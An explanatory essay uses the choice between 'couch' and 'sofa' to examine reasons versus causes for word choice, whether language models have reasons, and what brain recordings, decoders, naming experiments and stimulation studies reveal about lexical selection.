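Perhaps everyone in the guest's family said "couch", and she has always said it too. That habit would be a cause of her word, but it would be her reason only if she took it to count in the word's favour. Brain recordings could show that "couch" becomes active sooner or more strongly than "sofa" whenever she talks about such a seat. That would be good evidence of a standing preference, but not that the preference came from her family. For that, a researcher would need to know how her parents talked, perhaps from home videos. It would also help to know whether she says "couch" even to people who have just said "sofa", since she could have the habit without it having determined her word on a particular morning.

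Suppose instead that her host said "couch" a minute earlier. Hearing the word may have made it easier to retrieve. The philosopher Sandis gives the example of a man who smells fresh bread and goes into the shop to buy a loaf. The smell motivates him, but it is not his reason for buying the bread. Or the guest may have noticed her host's word and repeated it to be polite.

Neural data could in principle confirm that a trace of his word influenced hers, most convincingly if disrupting the trace changed what she said. But such a trace would be likely whether she was echoing him or being polite. It would be more useful to know whether she also picks up words from the radio, where she has no one to be polite to, and whether she would stop using his word if she learned that he didn't care which word she used. Her own explanation is also evidence, although experiments show that people can be sincerely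 wrong about why they acted.

A wish to sound informal, together with a belief that "couch" sounds informal, would be a reason of the kind Davidson described. Neural data alone could not confirm that this was the guest's reason. The researcher would first have to know that she regards "couch" as the more informal word, which not every speaker does, and that she cared about sounding informal that morning. Her other word choices, such as whether she said "kids" or "children", could help show this. A decoder fitted to her earlier conversations might then help answer Davidson's question of whether the wish influenced this word or was merely present while habit produced it.

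She may also have had no reason. Recordings might show that "couch" and "sofa" were equally active until a small fluctuation favoured "couch". That would fit the answer without confirming it, because a faint preference could also have decided between two equally active words. Many conversations would provide better evidence. If her choice between the words does not vary with her listener, the occasion or what other people have just said, there would be little left for a reason to explain. The fluctuation could then explain, in Lipton's sense, why she said "couch" rather than "sofa", although it would not be a reason.

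### Whether a language model has reasons

A language model's use of "couch" can be explained in similar ways. The word may have been more common in its training text, the user may have written it earlier, or the random draw may have selected it. An operator may also have instructed the model to sound informal. This instruction is more like a reason than the other causes are, because it counts in favour of "couch" and can also make the word more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether it could be the model's own reason.

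Bennett and Hacker denied that computers think. They argued that a computer does not even calculate, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. People use computers to get the results of calculations, as they once used slide rules. They added that someone who ascribes thoughts to a computer is mistaken but does not commit the part-whole fallacy, since the computer is not part of a larger thinker.

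But their general test, taken from Wittgenstein, is whether a thing behaves like a living human being. They wrote in 2006, when no computer could hold much of a conversation. A language model now answers questions and defends its wording when a user objects, so it comes closer to passing than a slide rule does. They could still reply that it has no body, does not move around looking for things and has nothing to lose by offending someone.

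Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), urges caution for a different reason. He argues that asking a model a factual question amounts to asking which words are likely to follow, given the patterns in human text. He thinks a bare model does not literally have beliefs, though it may become more apt to say that models do as engineers build them into systems that can check what they say against the world. A model without beliefs lacks one of the two parts of a reason in Davidson's sense.

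Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what models do in conversation, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that a system that does these things also has beliefs, desires and intentions. They think facts about next-token prediction no more refute this than facts about neurons refute the claim that people have beliefs. Critics can object to the starting point, because they also dispute whether a model really answers questions or only produces text that serves as an answer.

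Some of the disagreement is about what a person is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some philosophers reserve personal-level explanation for rational, reflective agents who can be held responsible, while most cognitive scientists will ascribe abilities such as language competence to an artificial system as a whole. Dennett considered the ideas that treating something as a person is part of what makes it one, and that a person must be able to reciprocate. A user who thanks a model for its tact is treating it somewhat like a person, but it is unclear whether the model reciprocates by replying politely.

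Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, a model would not have a reason for every word it produces. Suppose that an instruction to sound informal raises the probability of "couch" to 0.8 and leaves "sofa" with 0.15. If the random draw then gives "sofa", nobody could give the instruction as the reason for that word, because the instruction made it less likely.

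## What brain scans show about the words people produce

Someone who doubts that neurons contain the guest's reason can still ask how her brain arrived at "couch". Researchers can study this with scanners that work from outside the skull, which cover the whole brain and are suitable for healthy volunteers. Brain recordings of people speaking or typing have revealed more about how a meaning becomes words than about how a speaker chooses between two words for the same thing.

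### Timing and averaging in fMRI

The fMRI signal peaks about five seconds after the neural activity that causes it. At two or three words a second, the guest could say another dozen words in that time. Each would trigger its own blood response, so the response to "couch" would overlap with the responses to the words before and after it.

Researchers allow for the delay by letting each word affect several later images. Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, took an image every second and used delays of two to seven seconds. Their equation has this form:

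y(t) = β₂x(t − 2) + β₃x(t − 3) + … + β₇x(t − 7)

Here y(t) is the activity of one voxel at second t, x(t − 2) is the embedding of what the person said two seconds earlier, and each β is a list of fitted weights. Six seconds of speech, or about 15 words, contribute to every image. With hours of recordings, researchers can estimate the average contribution of each second, because similar words turn up in many different combinations. But the equation can't show when, within a second, the guest chose "couch". Yamashita and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a second, which would blend "couch" with "on the".

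The voxels were cubes 2 mm on a side, and about 64,000 to 72,000 of them covered one person's cortex. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so an average voxel contains well over 200,000. If 1,000 of these neurons fire ten times a second for "couch" and twice for "sofa", while another 1,000 do the reverse, the total is 12,000 spikes a second for either word. The voxel therefore looks the same whichever word the person picks, even though all 2,000 neurons fire at different rates for the two words.

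The cancellation is rarely perfect. With 1,010 cells of the first kind and 990 of the second, the totals are 12,080 and 11,920, a difference of just over 1 per cent. A decoder that combines many voxels with such small imbalances can sometimes tell apart words that no single voxel separates. But the differences have to be larger than the noise, and the differences between near-synonyms are likely to be small.

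### Why an active region does not identify a process

A brain scan that shows activity in a speaker's left frontal lobe does not establish that she was searching for a word, even if the region is usually active when people do so. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack drew attention to the weakness of inferring a mental process from brain activity, which he called reverse inference. Experiments show how often a region is active when people perform a certain process. To infer the process from the activity, a researcher also needs to know how often the region is active when people are doing something else.

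Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose the region is active during 90 per cent of word searches and 60 per cent of other moments, and a researcher puts the probability of a search at 0.5 before looking at the scan. The activity raises that probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If the region were active during just 10 per cent of other moments, the probability would rise to 0.9.

This kind of inference works poorly for language regions because they respond to so many aspects of language. Hu, Small and colleagues (2022), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language-selective network …*, tested 41 people in three experiments. In the main one, 29 people described photographs of events ("The girl is smelling a flower"), named unrelated objects ("accordion, ladder, apple") or read out nonsense words such as "blolt". Naming objects requires finding words, unlike reading out nonsense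 words, so the researchers treated the extra brain activity during naming as a sign of word retrieval. They also compared describing an event with naming objects to isolate phrase building.

The language network responded both to finding words and to building phrases. Building phrases had the stronger effect and raised activity in every region of the network. Every region also responded more when people produced language than when they read it, and no region inside or outside the network was used only for building phrases in speech. Fourteen of the participants repeated the tasks on a scanner-safe keyboard, and typing sentences also engaged the network. Activity in one of these regions while the guest speaks could therefore mean that she is looking for "couch", fitting it into a sentence or understanding something her host has just said.

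Results also differ on which brain regions are reliably active when people produce sentences. *Commonalities and Asymmetries in the Neurobiological Infrastructure for Language Production and Comprehension* compares two meta-analyses of sentence production. One found no reliable activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, and the other found reliable activity only there.

Hu and colleagues' choice of photographs limits what their study can show about word choice. They collected 12,000 written descriptions of 400 photographs and measured how much the wording varied. They kept the 200 photographs with the least variation and used 128 of those in the scanner. This made the comparison cleaner, but it removed the pictures that would have given speakers the most freedom in choosing words. A photograph that half the volunteers described with "couch" and half with "sofa" would have been more likely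 to drop out.

### Conversations and recalled sentences

Yamashita and colleagues gave their speakers much more freedom. Eight native speakers of Japanese lay in a scanner and talked with an experimenter about 27 topics, such as their favourite classes, for about seven minutes per topic. Each participant had roughly three hours of unscripted conversation and did about half of the talking.

The researchers ran the transcripts through a Japanese language model, with 1 to 32 seconds of preceding conversation as context. They fitted one set of weights to what each person said and another to what the person heard, then tested both on a session left out of the fitting. Testing on a separate session avoids the leakage between neighbouring moments that inflated some earlier brain scores. The predictions succeeded across wide areas of cortex but were often weak. Some of the analyses counted a voxel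 as well predicted if the correlation exceeded 0.05, or 0.25 per cent of the variance.

Next, the researchers swapped the weights, using those for speaking to predict activity during listening and vice versa. Predictions became considerably worse, though they still worked in parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes. In the voxels where speaking and listening accounted for much of the same variance, the two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated. Such a voxel may respond to some features of the guest's own words and to different features of her host's. Noise in the fitted weights would also lower the correlation, so the real difference may be smaller than it appears. Even so, the result suggests caution in applying findings from listeners to speakers.

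Speaking and listening also differed in how much context was useful. Embeddings of the person's own speech explained the most additional variance with 1 to 4 seconds of context, whereas embeddings of the other person's speech did so with 16 to 32 seconds. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that a listener has to build up the meaning of a whole discussion, while a speaker has to stay flexible and respond quickly. Another possibility is that the speaker already knows what she intends to say, and giving the language model more of the preceding words doesn't supply that information.

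If her host had said "couch" a minute earlier, his word would fall outside even the longest context in the study, so the analysis could not detect its influence on her, however strong.

Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek (2024), in *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*, used controlled sentences instead of spontaneous speech to study how the brain represents who did what to whom. "The surfer sees the violinist" and "The violinist sees the surfer" contain the same words, so a list of the words isn't enough to distinguish them. Forty Dutch speakers read sentences like these at 150 milliseconds a word and said each one aloud after a short number task. Earlier experiments suggest that people then rebuild the sentence from its meaning, because the number task disrupts their memory of the exact words. Half the sentences were passive, which let the researchers separate the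 effect of a person's role in the event from that of the noun's position in the sentence.

Giglio and colleagues compared three descriptions of each sentence. The first listed the kinds of words in it, the second added who acted and who was acted on, and the third tied these roles to the kind of event. Sentence meaning was related to activity in a large network in the left hemisphere when people produced the sentences, and the patterns were similar when people read them. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, the third description accounted for some activity that the words alone did not.

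But these descriptions classed the 16 nouns only as athletes or musicians, and the 16 verbs only as contact or perception. The equations could distinguish a musician who kicks an athlete from an athlete who kicks a musician, but they could not distinguish a violinist from a cellist. A similar study of the guest's sentence might find a person, an act of resting and a piece of furniture, which would be the same whether she said "couch" or "sofa".

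### What happens before a typed word

MEG and EEG are fast enough to follow a single word, but the facial muscles used in speaking interfere with both. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, avoided much of this problem by asking people to type. Thirty-five skilled typists read a sentence, held it briefly in memory and typed it while the researchers recorded their brain activity with MEG or EEG.

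The researchers then tried to decode four things from the recordings, one moment at a time: the letter, the syllable, the word by itself and the word in its context. They used contextual embeddings from GPT-2 for the word in its context. Information about the context and the word rose first, followed by the syllable and then the letter. With MEG, information about a word was detectable from 1.5 seconds before the typist began it. The first syllable became detectable about half a second before the word began, and the first letter 220 milliseconds before. After the word, information about the letters faded first and information about the context faded last.

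This order fits the traditional account, in which a speaker selects a word before preparing its form. But the stages evidently overlapped a great deal, which any strictly sequential version of that account would have to accommodate. A typical word took 0.8 seconds to type but remained detectable in brain activity for nearly 1.4 seconds after the typist finished it. At some moments, the researchers could decode five successive letters at once, because the pattern for each letter kept changing, so that the letter a typist was about to press looked different from the one she had just pressed.

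The signals were faint. At its peak, the MEG decoder identified the first letter only 8.1 percentage points more accurately than chance, and the EEG decoder 1.6 points. Correlations between decoded and actual embeddings peaked at 0.17 for words and 0.13 for words in context. The earliest signal for a word may also come partly from the words before it, because the typist is still busy with them. Schönmann and colleagues found the same problem in recordings of listeners.

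More importantly for word choice, the typists did not decide what to write, because each word was fixed before they started typing. An early signal for "couch" in such an experiment would therefore show someone remembering the word and preparing to type it, not choosing it over "sofa".

### Thinking of something to say

People asked for an original idea do have to choose what to say. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 170 people as they thought of creative uses for everyday objects and, in a control task, of the objects' ordinary properties. Given "kite", one person offered "a paper to write on" as a use and "rectangular" as a property.

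Each person had considered only about 23 objects per task, too few to fit an encoding model, so the researchers compared similarities between objects instead. Twenty-three objects make 253 pairs, and for each pair the researchers measured how much the brain patterns differed and how much a language model's activations differed. The brain and the model are aligned if the pairs that differ most in the brain also tend to differ most in the model.

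The models had between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. Models that produced more original uses were better aligned with two brain networks associated with creative thinking, and larger models were better aligned with one of them. Both relationships were clearest in the model's activations after it had read the instructions but before it had written anything, and they weakened once it began to answer. The alignment therefore probably has more to do with how people and models take in an object and a task than with how they arrive at a particular answer.

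Training also affected how well the models aligned with brain activity. Ismayilzada and colleagues grouped the human answers by how creative four raters had found them. A version of Llama trained for creativity aligned with brain activity from the more creative answers but, unlike other versions, not with activity from the less creative ones. A version trained on step-by-step reasoning aligned negatively with activity from the more creative answers. These differences concern ideas. The study did not examine wording, such as whether someone who thinks of writing on a kite calls it "paper" or "a sheet".

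### How a scan becomes a sentence

Yang and colleagues point out that text decoded from brain activity can represent three different achievements: picking the right item from a set of candidates, transcribing the exact words, or reconstructing the meaning. The best-known fMRI decoder reconstructs the meaning, though news reports about machines that turn brain scans into text can give the impression that the words come straight from the brain.

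An earlier decoder, in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, represented a sentence as the average of the meanings of its content words. Such an average can separate a sentence about furniture from one about music, but it is the same for "The surfer sees the violinist" and its reverse. To produce running text, a decoder needs some way of putting words in order. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used a language model for this. The decoder works as follows:

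1. A person listens to stories in a scanner, and the researchers fit an encoding model to that person's brain activity. According to notes on the study by Matuschak, this took 16 hours of recordings per person.
2. For a new recording, a language model proposes several ways in which the text might continue.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each proposed wording should produce.
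4. The program keeps the wordings whose predictions best match the recording, drops the others and goes back to the second step.

The scan ranks sentences that the language model has written. If the model never generates "couch", the word can't appear in the output, even if the person heard it clearly.

Tang and colleagues published the output for three people who heard the same story, about a woman who jumps out of a car and later meets a stranger. These are some short extracts:

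| What the person heard | What the decoder produced |
|---|---|
| "i was crying i had no wallet" | "i was crying i didn't have my purse" |
| "i don't have my driver's license yet" | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
| "you got a cigarette" | "asked if i wanted a beer" |
| "i had no wallet but i was ok" | "i don't have any friends that have one" |

The first two examples are among the closest matches. In the third, the decoded text correctly has one person asking another about something, but the object is wrong. The last has little to do with the story, and the output contains long stretches like it. Cigarettes are central to the plot, but the word "cigarette" doesn't appear in the first six and a half minutes of any of the three decoded versions.

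Counting errors can be a misleading way to judge such output. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words one would have to replace, insert or delete to recover the original, divided by the original's word count. If the original is "I slept on the couch", the output "I slept on the roof" needs one change, so its error rate is 0.2. "She spent the night on his settee" is much closer in meaning but needs six changes, an error rate of 1.2. Matuschak gives rates of 0.92 to 0.94 for the Tang decoder and notes that they are a poor measure of how well it captures the gist.

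What happens with "couch" and "sofa" follows from Bayes' rule:

P(wording | scan) ∝ P(scan | wording) × P(wording)

The first factor on the right comes from the encoding model and the second from the language model. If the embeddings of "couch" and "sofa" are nearly the same, the encoding model predicts nearly the same activity for both, and the scan can't separate them. The toy model gives the two words probabilities of 0.57 and 0.35, so the odds in favour of "couch" stay at about 1.6 to 1, the same as before the scan. A program that followed this rule would print "couch" even if the person had heard "sofa". If a program instead used the language model only to propose words and ranked them by the scan, its choice between the two would probably depend on noise.

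The scan does contribute information about what a person is thinking. When two stories played at once, the decoder picked up the one the listener was paying attention to, according to Nature Asia. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that it failed when listeners named animals or told themselves another story instead, and that it worked only for the person it was trained on. Tang and colleagues also tested it on stories people told silently in their heads, which is closer to speaking than listening is, and it recovered some of the meaning.

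Some later decoders separate more clearly what comes from the brain recording and what the language model adds. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 system for EEG, extracts keywords from the recording and has a language model write a sentence around them. Its developers argue that EEG carries a compressed version of a sentence's meaning and is a poor basis for recovering every word. They report that the keywords add information about the particular sentence beyond what the language model could have guessed. However, the keywords come from a fixed list, and the language model supplies the rest of the sentence.

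*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, published in 2025, tries to identify words from MEG and EEG recordings. With a vocabulary of 50 words, its decoder ranked the right word first 20 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. The decoder needs the timing of each word, and the researchers tested it on people who were reading or listening. An earlier study that also used 50 words reached 39.5 per cent with electrodes implanted over the areas that control speech movements.

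Accuracy rises quickly when the researchers average the brain's responses to many presentations of the same word, because the noise cancels out. In an experiment, they can present "couch" as often as they like. But the guest said it once, and if she said it again the next morning, it might be for a different reason.

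## How the brain selects one word among several candidates

Lexical selection is the step at which a speaker settles on one of the words that fit her meaning. It takes a fraction of a second, and its only outward trace is the word itself. Psychologists study it by activating other words while a person is trying to name something and measuring how much longer she takes to say the name. Researchers have repeated some of these experiments with patients who have electrodes on the brain. Surgeons can also disturb a small area of cortex and listen for whether the patient says the wrong word.

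### The cost of related words

In one kind of experiment, a person names a picture while ignoring a word printed on it. She usually takes longer to say "dog" if the printed word is "cat" than if it is "pen". In another kind, called blocked naming, she names the same few pictures repeatedly, in blocks that either contain a single category, such as animals, or mix several. Each picture appears in both kinds of block, so researchers can compare how long the same word takes in each. People are usually slower in the single-category blocks, an effect known as semantic interference.

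The effect is small, averaging 43 milliseconds in the patients whom Riès and colleagues tested with blocked naming, and it varied widely between patients (the standard deviation was 82 milliseconds). It also grew as the pictures were repeated. The first time through a block, interference can be absent or even reversed, because thinking about a dog activates features that a cat shares, such as fur and four legs, and this makes the cat easier to name, an effect called semantic priming. Related words can therefore both help and hinder a speaker, and psychologists disagree about why they hinder.

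### Selection by competition

The traditional explanation is that active words compete. Ardi Roelofs, who developed the standard theory of word production with Levelt and Meyer, gave this idea a precise form in a computer model that advances in small steps of time. If the speaker has not yet selected the target word, her chance of selecting it at the next step is

P(select target) = a(target) / Σ a(j)

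Here a(target) is the activation of the target, and the denominator is the total activation of all the active words. If the activations stay constant, she needs 1 / P steps on average.

Suppose someone is naming a picture of a dog. "Dog" has an activation of 6, "cat" 3 and "horse" 1. The chance of selecting "dog" at each step is 6 / 10, or 0.6, and selection takes about 1.7 steps on average. If the person has just named a cat, the activation of "cat" might be 5 instead of 3. "Dog" still has an activation of 6, but the total is now 12, so the chance of selecting "dog" at each step falls to 0.5 and the average rises to 2 steps.

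The formula in Roelofs's model and softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, both divide one word's value by a total. Under softmax, a larger share for "sofa" makes the program print "sofa" more often. In Roelofs's model, the speaker is looking for the name of a dog, so she still says "dog" when "cat" gets a larger share, but she takes longer to say it.

So the formula requires a single right word, but the guest's meaning fits both "couch" and "sofa". One possible extension would let her accept either. If "couch" had an activation of 6, "sofa" 3 and an unsuitable word 1, her chances at each step would be 0.6 for "couch", 0.3 for "sofa" and 0.1 for selecting neither and trying again. She would say "couch" two times in three. The activations would explain why "couch" was more likely, but chance would determine which word she said on any given morning, much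 as it does when a program draws a token.

Peterson and Savoy's experiments with pictures that have two everyday names suggest that people begin to prepare the sounds of both names before saying one. Soon after seeing a picture of a couch, people were quicker to read aloud "count", which begins like "couch", and also "soda", which begins like "sofa". After a longer delay, only the word that began like the more common name was still read faster. Levelt and colleagues treated near-synonyms as an exception to their theory, proposing that a speaker may select both words and start preparing both sounds. If they are right, a speaker may decide between "couch" and "sofa" later than between "couch" and "chair".

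### Slowing without competition

In 2007 Bradford Mahon and colleagues reported that a closely related word did not slow a speaker more than a distantly related one, as would be expected if related words slow speech by competing. People named a picture of a horse at least as quickly with "zebra" printed on it as with "whale", although a horse is more like a zebra than a whale. They also named a picture of a bed faster with "sleep" printed on it than with "shoot".

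Mahon and colleagues proposed that people automatically prepare to say a printed word and have to discard it before they can say the picture's name. They take longer to discard a word that could be a sensible answer. If the picture shows an animal, "zebra" and "whale" are both possible names, but if it shows a piece of furniture, "sleep" is not. On this account, the delay comes after the speaker has selected the right word, so researchers can learn little about selection from naming times.

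Defenders of the competition theory can reply that a related word also activates the target. The table shows how this would affect the dog example.

| What has changed | "dog" | "cat" | "horse" | Chance of selecting "dog" per step | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| "Cat" is more active | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Cat" and "dog" are both more active | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

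In the last row, the extra activation of "dog" exactly cancels the slowing. If "dog" received any more activation, the speaker would be faster than if she had seen no related word. The competition account can therefore fit slower, equal or faster naming, depending on how far activation spreads. This makes it compatible with Mahon's results, but also means that naming times alone are unlikely to refute it.

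Mahon's explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why people slow down in blocked naming, where there is no printed word to discard. In 2010 Gary Oppenheim, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz offered an explanation based on learning. In their computer model, naming a dog strengthens the connections from its features to the word "dog" and weakens the connections from the same features to "cat". When a picture of a cat appears later, "cat" receives less activation than it otherwise would, so the speaker takes longer to find it.

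In a simplified version, a speaker might select a word as soon as it has gathered 30 units of activation, regardless of how active other words are. A word that gains 6 units per step needs 5 steps. If earlier naming has weakened its connections so that it gains only 5 units per step, it needs 6 steps. The delay comes from weaker activation of the target word, whereas in Roelofs's model it comes from stronger activation of competing words. Interference can persist after a person has named several unrelated pictures, which a lasting change in connections explains more easily than activation that fades.

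If learning works this way, each time the guest says "couch", the word becomes slightly easier for her to retrieve, and "sofa" becomes slightly harder. A preference that began by accident could become a habit without her ever having a reason for it. A language model does not form habits this way while it writes, because its parameters normally stay fixed.

### Recordings during naming

Riès and colleagues used blocked naming to look for selection in the brain. About half of the 617 usable electrodes responded during the task. The researchers treated extra activity in single-category blocks as a sign that selection was difficult, and extra activity in mixed blocks as a sign that patients were activating words without help from priming.

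In the left inferior temporal gyrus, on the lower side of the temporal lobe, activity at first showed signs of priming, then changed to signs of interference between 400 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Only four of the patients in this analysis had electrodes there, and three of them showed the early priming. Interference also increased from about 400 milliseconds in parts of the frontal lobe, while priming increased in other areas. Signs of activation and selection therefore appeared in both lobes, which doesn't fit theories in which the temporal lobe activates the candidates and a separate mechanism in the frontal lobe chooses among them.

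The results also don't settle the dispute about competition. Activity might increase because "cat" is a strong rival to "dog", or because learning has weakened "dog" and the brain has to work harder to retrieve it. Riès and colleagues point out that they did not design the experiment to tell these explanations apart.

Riès and colleagues analysed one patient's results separately, and these offer a hint about cause. His seizures began near the pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and related pictures slowed him by 321 milliseconds, more than three standard deviations above the average for the others. Riès and colleagues suggest that the area helps people overcome interference. But he also made many errors, so he may have found the whole task difficult.

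Yujing Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the number of candidates more directly. Patients completed sentences that allowed few or many endings, much as "The square root of 4 is" allows one and "I slept on the" allows several. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, was more active before patients completed the more open sentences, and its activity better predicted what the posterior temporal lobe would do next. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that more words were active and competing. However, an open sentence also gives less help in finding any ending, so some of the extra activity could reflect a harder search rather than competition between words already found.

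Conner, Kadipasaoglu and colleagues (2019), in *Network dynamics of Broca's area during word selection*, used pictures with different numbers of possible names. Their 27 patients, 22 of whom had electrodes over the left hemisphere, each named about 200 drawings of common objects, such as a couch, giving one word for each. As a control, patients said "scrambled" when they saw a scrambled picture, which required speech but no search for a name.

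For each pair of brain areas, the researchers calculated whether activity was unusually high in both on the same trials. They repeated this with short delays between the areas to see whether one tended to lead the other. During retrieval, activity in two parts of Broca's area was linked. When patients began to speak, activity in Broca's area was linked with activity in the motor cortex, and Conner and colleagues interpret this link as the end of selection. They concluded that the interactions behind retrieval, selection and the preparation of sounds ran in parallel, although each had its own pattern. Linked activity doesn't prove that one area drove the other, because a third could have driven both.

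Conner and colleagues took the number of possible names for each drawing from earlier tests of healthy people, and it may differ from the number a given patient had in mind. They also never showed a patient the same drawing twice, so nobody could compare a patient's brain activity when he called a drawing "couch" with his activity when he called the same drawing "sofa".

People don't usually speak in response to pictures, and they might retrieve words differently when answering a question. In a 2025 study that Schmerl describes in a New York University release, Leyao Yu and colleagues examined naming in response to both speech and pictures. Using recordings from 48 patients, they distinguished two networks in the left frontal lobe that overlapped in time and place. One was involved in preparing articulation and behaved the same way for both kinds of prompt. The other processed meaning, and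 its activity also reflected how surprising a word was when patients listened to sentences. The overlap helps explain why it is hard to tell whether activity in one part of the frontal lobe comes from choosing a word, preparing to say it or understanding the question.

### The order in which speakers plan words

To produce a sentence, a speaker has to prepare several words and say them in order. Morgan and colleagues could follow individual words because their patients used the same six nouns for single pictures and for scenes. The researchers trained decoders to recognise the brain activity for each noun when a patient named one character, then applied them while the same patient described a scene, to see which nouns were active and when.

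Morgan and colleagues report that nouns became active in the sensorimotor cortex, which controls the movements of speech, in the order in which patients said them. In the prefrontal cortex, the order depended on the structure of the sentence. For passive sentences such as "The chicken was poked by the nurse", the decoders also detected subjects (here "chicken") in the inferior frontal gyrus and objects ("nurse") in the middle frontal gyrus. The prefrontal cortex therefore does not seem to simply hold words in the order in which they will be said. Morgan and colleagues speculate that its dynamics may have influenced languages, nearly all of which put subjects before objects.

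When the guest said "I slept on the couch", she may have selected "couch" before she said "slept". A recording limited to the half-second before "couch" could therefore miss the choice and capture only the preparation for saying the word. The experiment suggests that the order of spoken words is a poor guide to the order in which a speaker chooses them.

### What stimulation and damage add

None of these recordings shows whether an area helps to produce a word or is merely active at the same time. Surgeons can test this before they remove brain tissue by applying a weak current to a small area of cortex while the patient talks or names pictures. They then try to spare the places where the current disrupts language.

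The kind of mistake a patient makes in naming an object can suggest which step failed. A patient who sees a shoe and says "foot" has probably activated roughly the right meaning but selected the wrong word. One who says "peg" for "leg" has more likely made an error in the sound. Silence is harder to interpret, because the patient may have failed to find a word or been unable to move his mouth.

Stimulating different brain areas disrupts different steps in producing a word. Stimulating the middle precentral gyrus, in the frontal lobe, can disturb the order of sounds. According to UCSF (2025), this area is the centre of a wide network that turns what a person wants to say into a sequence of instructions for the muscles. Someone who says a word with its sounds in the wrong order may therefore still have chosen the right word.

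Further back, the posterior superior temporal gyrus has been linked to choosing the grammatical form of a word, such as "talked" instead of "talk". Mass General's *How Does the Brain Transform Thoughts into Spoken Words?* reports that abnormal recordings from this area during stimulation were associated with failures to select the appropriate form. This is a choice between words of a sort, but grammar usually determines the right form, while it gives the guest no reason to prefer "couch" to "sofa".

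Lasting brain damage can reveal functions that a picture-naming test misses. In *Role for left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in self-generated, but not externally-cued, language*, Levy, Greicius and colleagues searched a database of 307 neurosurgical patients for damage linked to an unusual pattern of symptoms, in which patients had much more trouble producing language of their own accord than in response to a cue. The pattern was associated with damage to the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper inner part of the frontal lobe.

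In a naming experiment, a picture serves as a cue, but the guest may have had no cue for the remark about the couch. An area essential for starting such a remark could therefore look unimportant in a naming experiment. But Riès and colleagues' patient, whose seizures began in the same general part of the brain, had great difficulty even with pictures. One case and a statistical association are not enough to tell whether the area helps people begin speaking, choose between words, or both.

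Both methods are less precise than switching off one component of a machine. Current can affect fibres that connect distant areas, and tumours and operations damage neighbouring tissues together. In *New research gives insight to where your brain plans out your speech* (Hamilton, 2026), the neurologist Leigh Hochberg explains that the brain can also shift some of the work of a damaged speech area to an intact one. A patient who speaks normally after losing an area may therefore have relied on it before the damage.

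### Wernicke's area before speech

In the 1870s, Carl Wernicke described an area in the left temporal lobe that became known mainly for understanding speech. But people with damage there also say the wrong words. Their speech has a normal rhythm, but they may say "foot" for "shoe" or confuse words that sound alike. One explanation was that the area checks speech for errors, so damage stops people from noticing their mistakes. Another was that it helps produce the words.

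Alexander Silva, Edward Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published evidence for the second explanation in *Science* on 19 November 2026. As Live Science's *New study rewrites the role of a major speech hub in the brain* recounts, they combined three kinds of evidence:

- In 28 patients with epilepsy, cells in a small part of Wernicke's area became active about a quarter of a second before the patients spoke a word. The researchers could separate this signal from the response to the sound of the patients' own voices.
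- In 13 people whose Wernicke's area was undamaged, electrical stimulation of the same part just before they spoke caused word errors like those of Wernicke's patients.
- Among hundreds of people who had surgery for tumours in the temporal lobe, those whose operations had damaged Wernicke's area were much more likely to have trouble speaking afterwards.

The three kinds of evidence support one another. The recordings establish the timing, stimulation shows that disturbing the area can cause errors, and the surgical cases suggest that speakers also need the area outside experiments.

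The proofreading explanation is compatible with the timing, because Levelt's theory allows speakers to check a word silently before they say it. It fits the stimulation results less well. People seldom select the wrong word, so switching off this check should let few extra errors through, unless it usually catches far more errors than people say aloud.

### Word form or meaning

The signal's content matters more for word choice than its source. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New discovery rewrites medical understanding of how the human brain processes speech*, the signal carries information about a word's length, syllable count and how common it is in English. It does not mainly represent individual speech sounds or the movements needed to pronounce them. Activity also begins at the signal's source before it begins in the motor areas that control speech.

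In National Geographic's *A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (2026), Matt Leonard, one of the researchers, says the signal was stronger for a complex word such as "caterpillar" than for "cat", and stronger for familiar words. Chang similarly says in Hamilton that a stroke in Wernicke's area especially affects long words such as "hippopotamus". This would be expected if the area prepared the overall form of a word and long words needed more preparation.

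Length and number of syllables are properties of a word's form. Frequency is a property of the word as a whole, but it isn't part of the meaning, since synonyms can differ in how often people use them. The reported evidence therefore points to a plan for a word the speaker has already selected, not to the meaning she used to select it.

Comparing "couch", "sofa" and "coach" would test this more directly. "Couch" and "coach" both have one syllable and three speech sounds, but their meanings are unrelated. If the signal carries only these broad features of form, it should be more similar for "couch" and "coach" than for "couch" and "sofa", once researchers control for word frequency. If it mainly carries meaning, the reverse should be true. It might also carry some of both.

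The timing is compatible with a plan that follows selection. In the naming experiment by Riès and colleagues, signs of interference began about 400 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Morgan's patients began to speak after a median of 758 milliseconds. If the patients in the two studies were about equally fast, interference would have begun roughly 360 milliseconds before speech, about 100 milliseconds before the signal in Wernicke's area. This comparison is rough because the tasks and patients were different.

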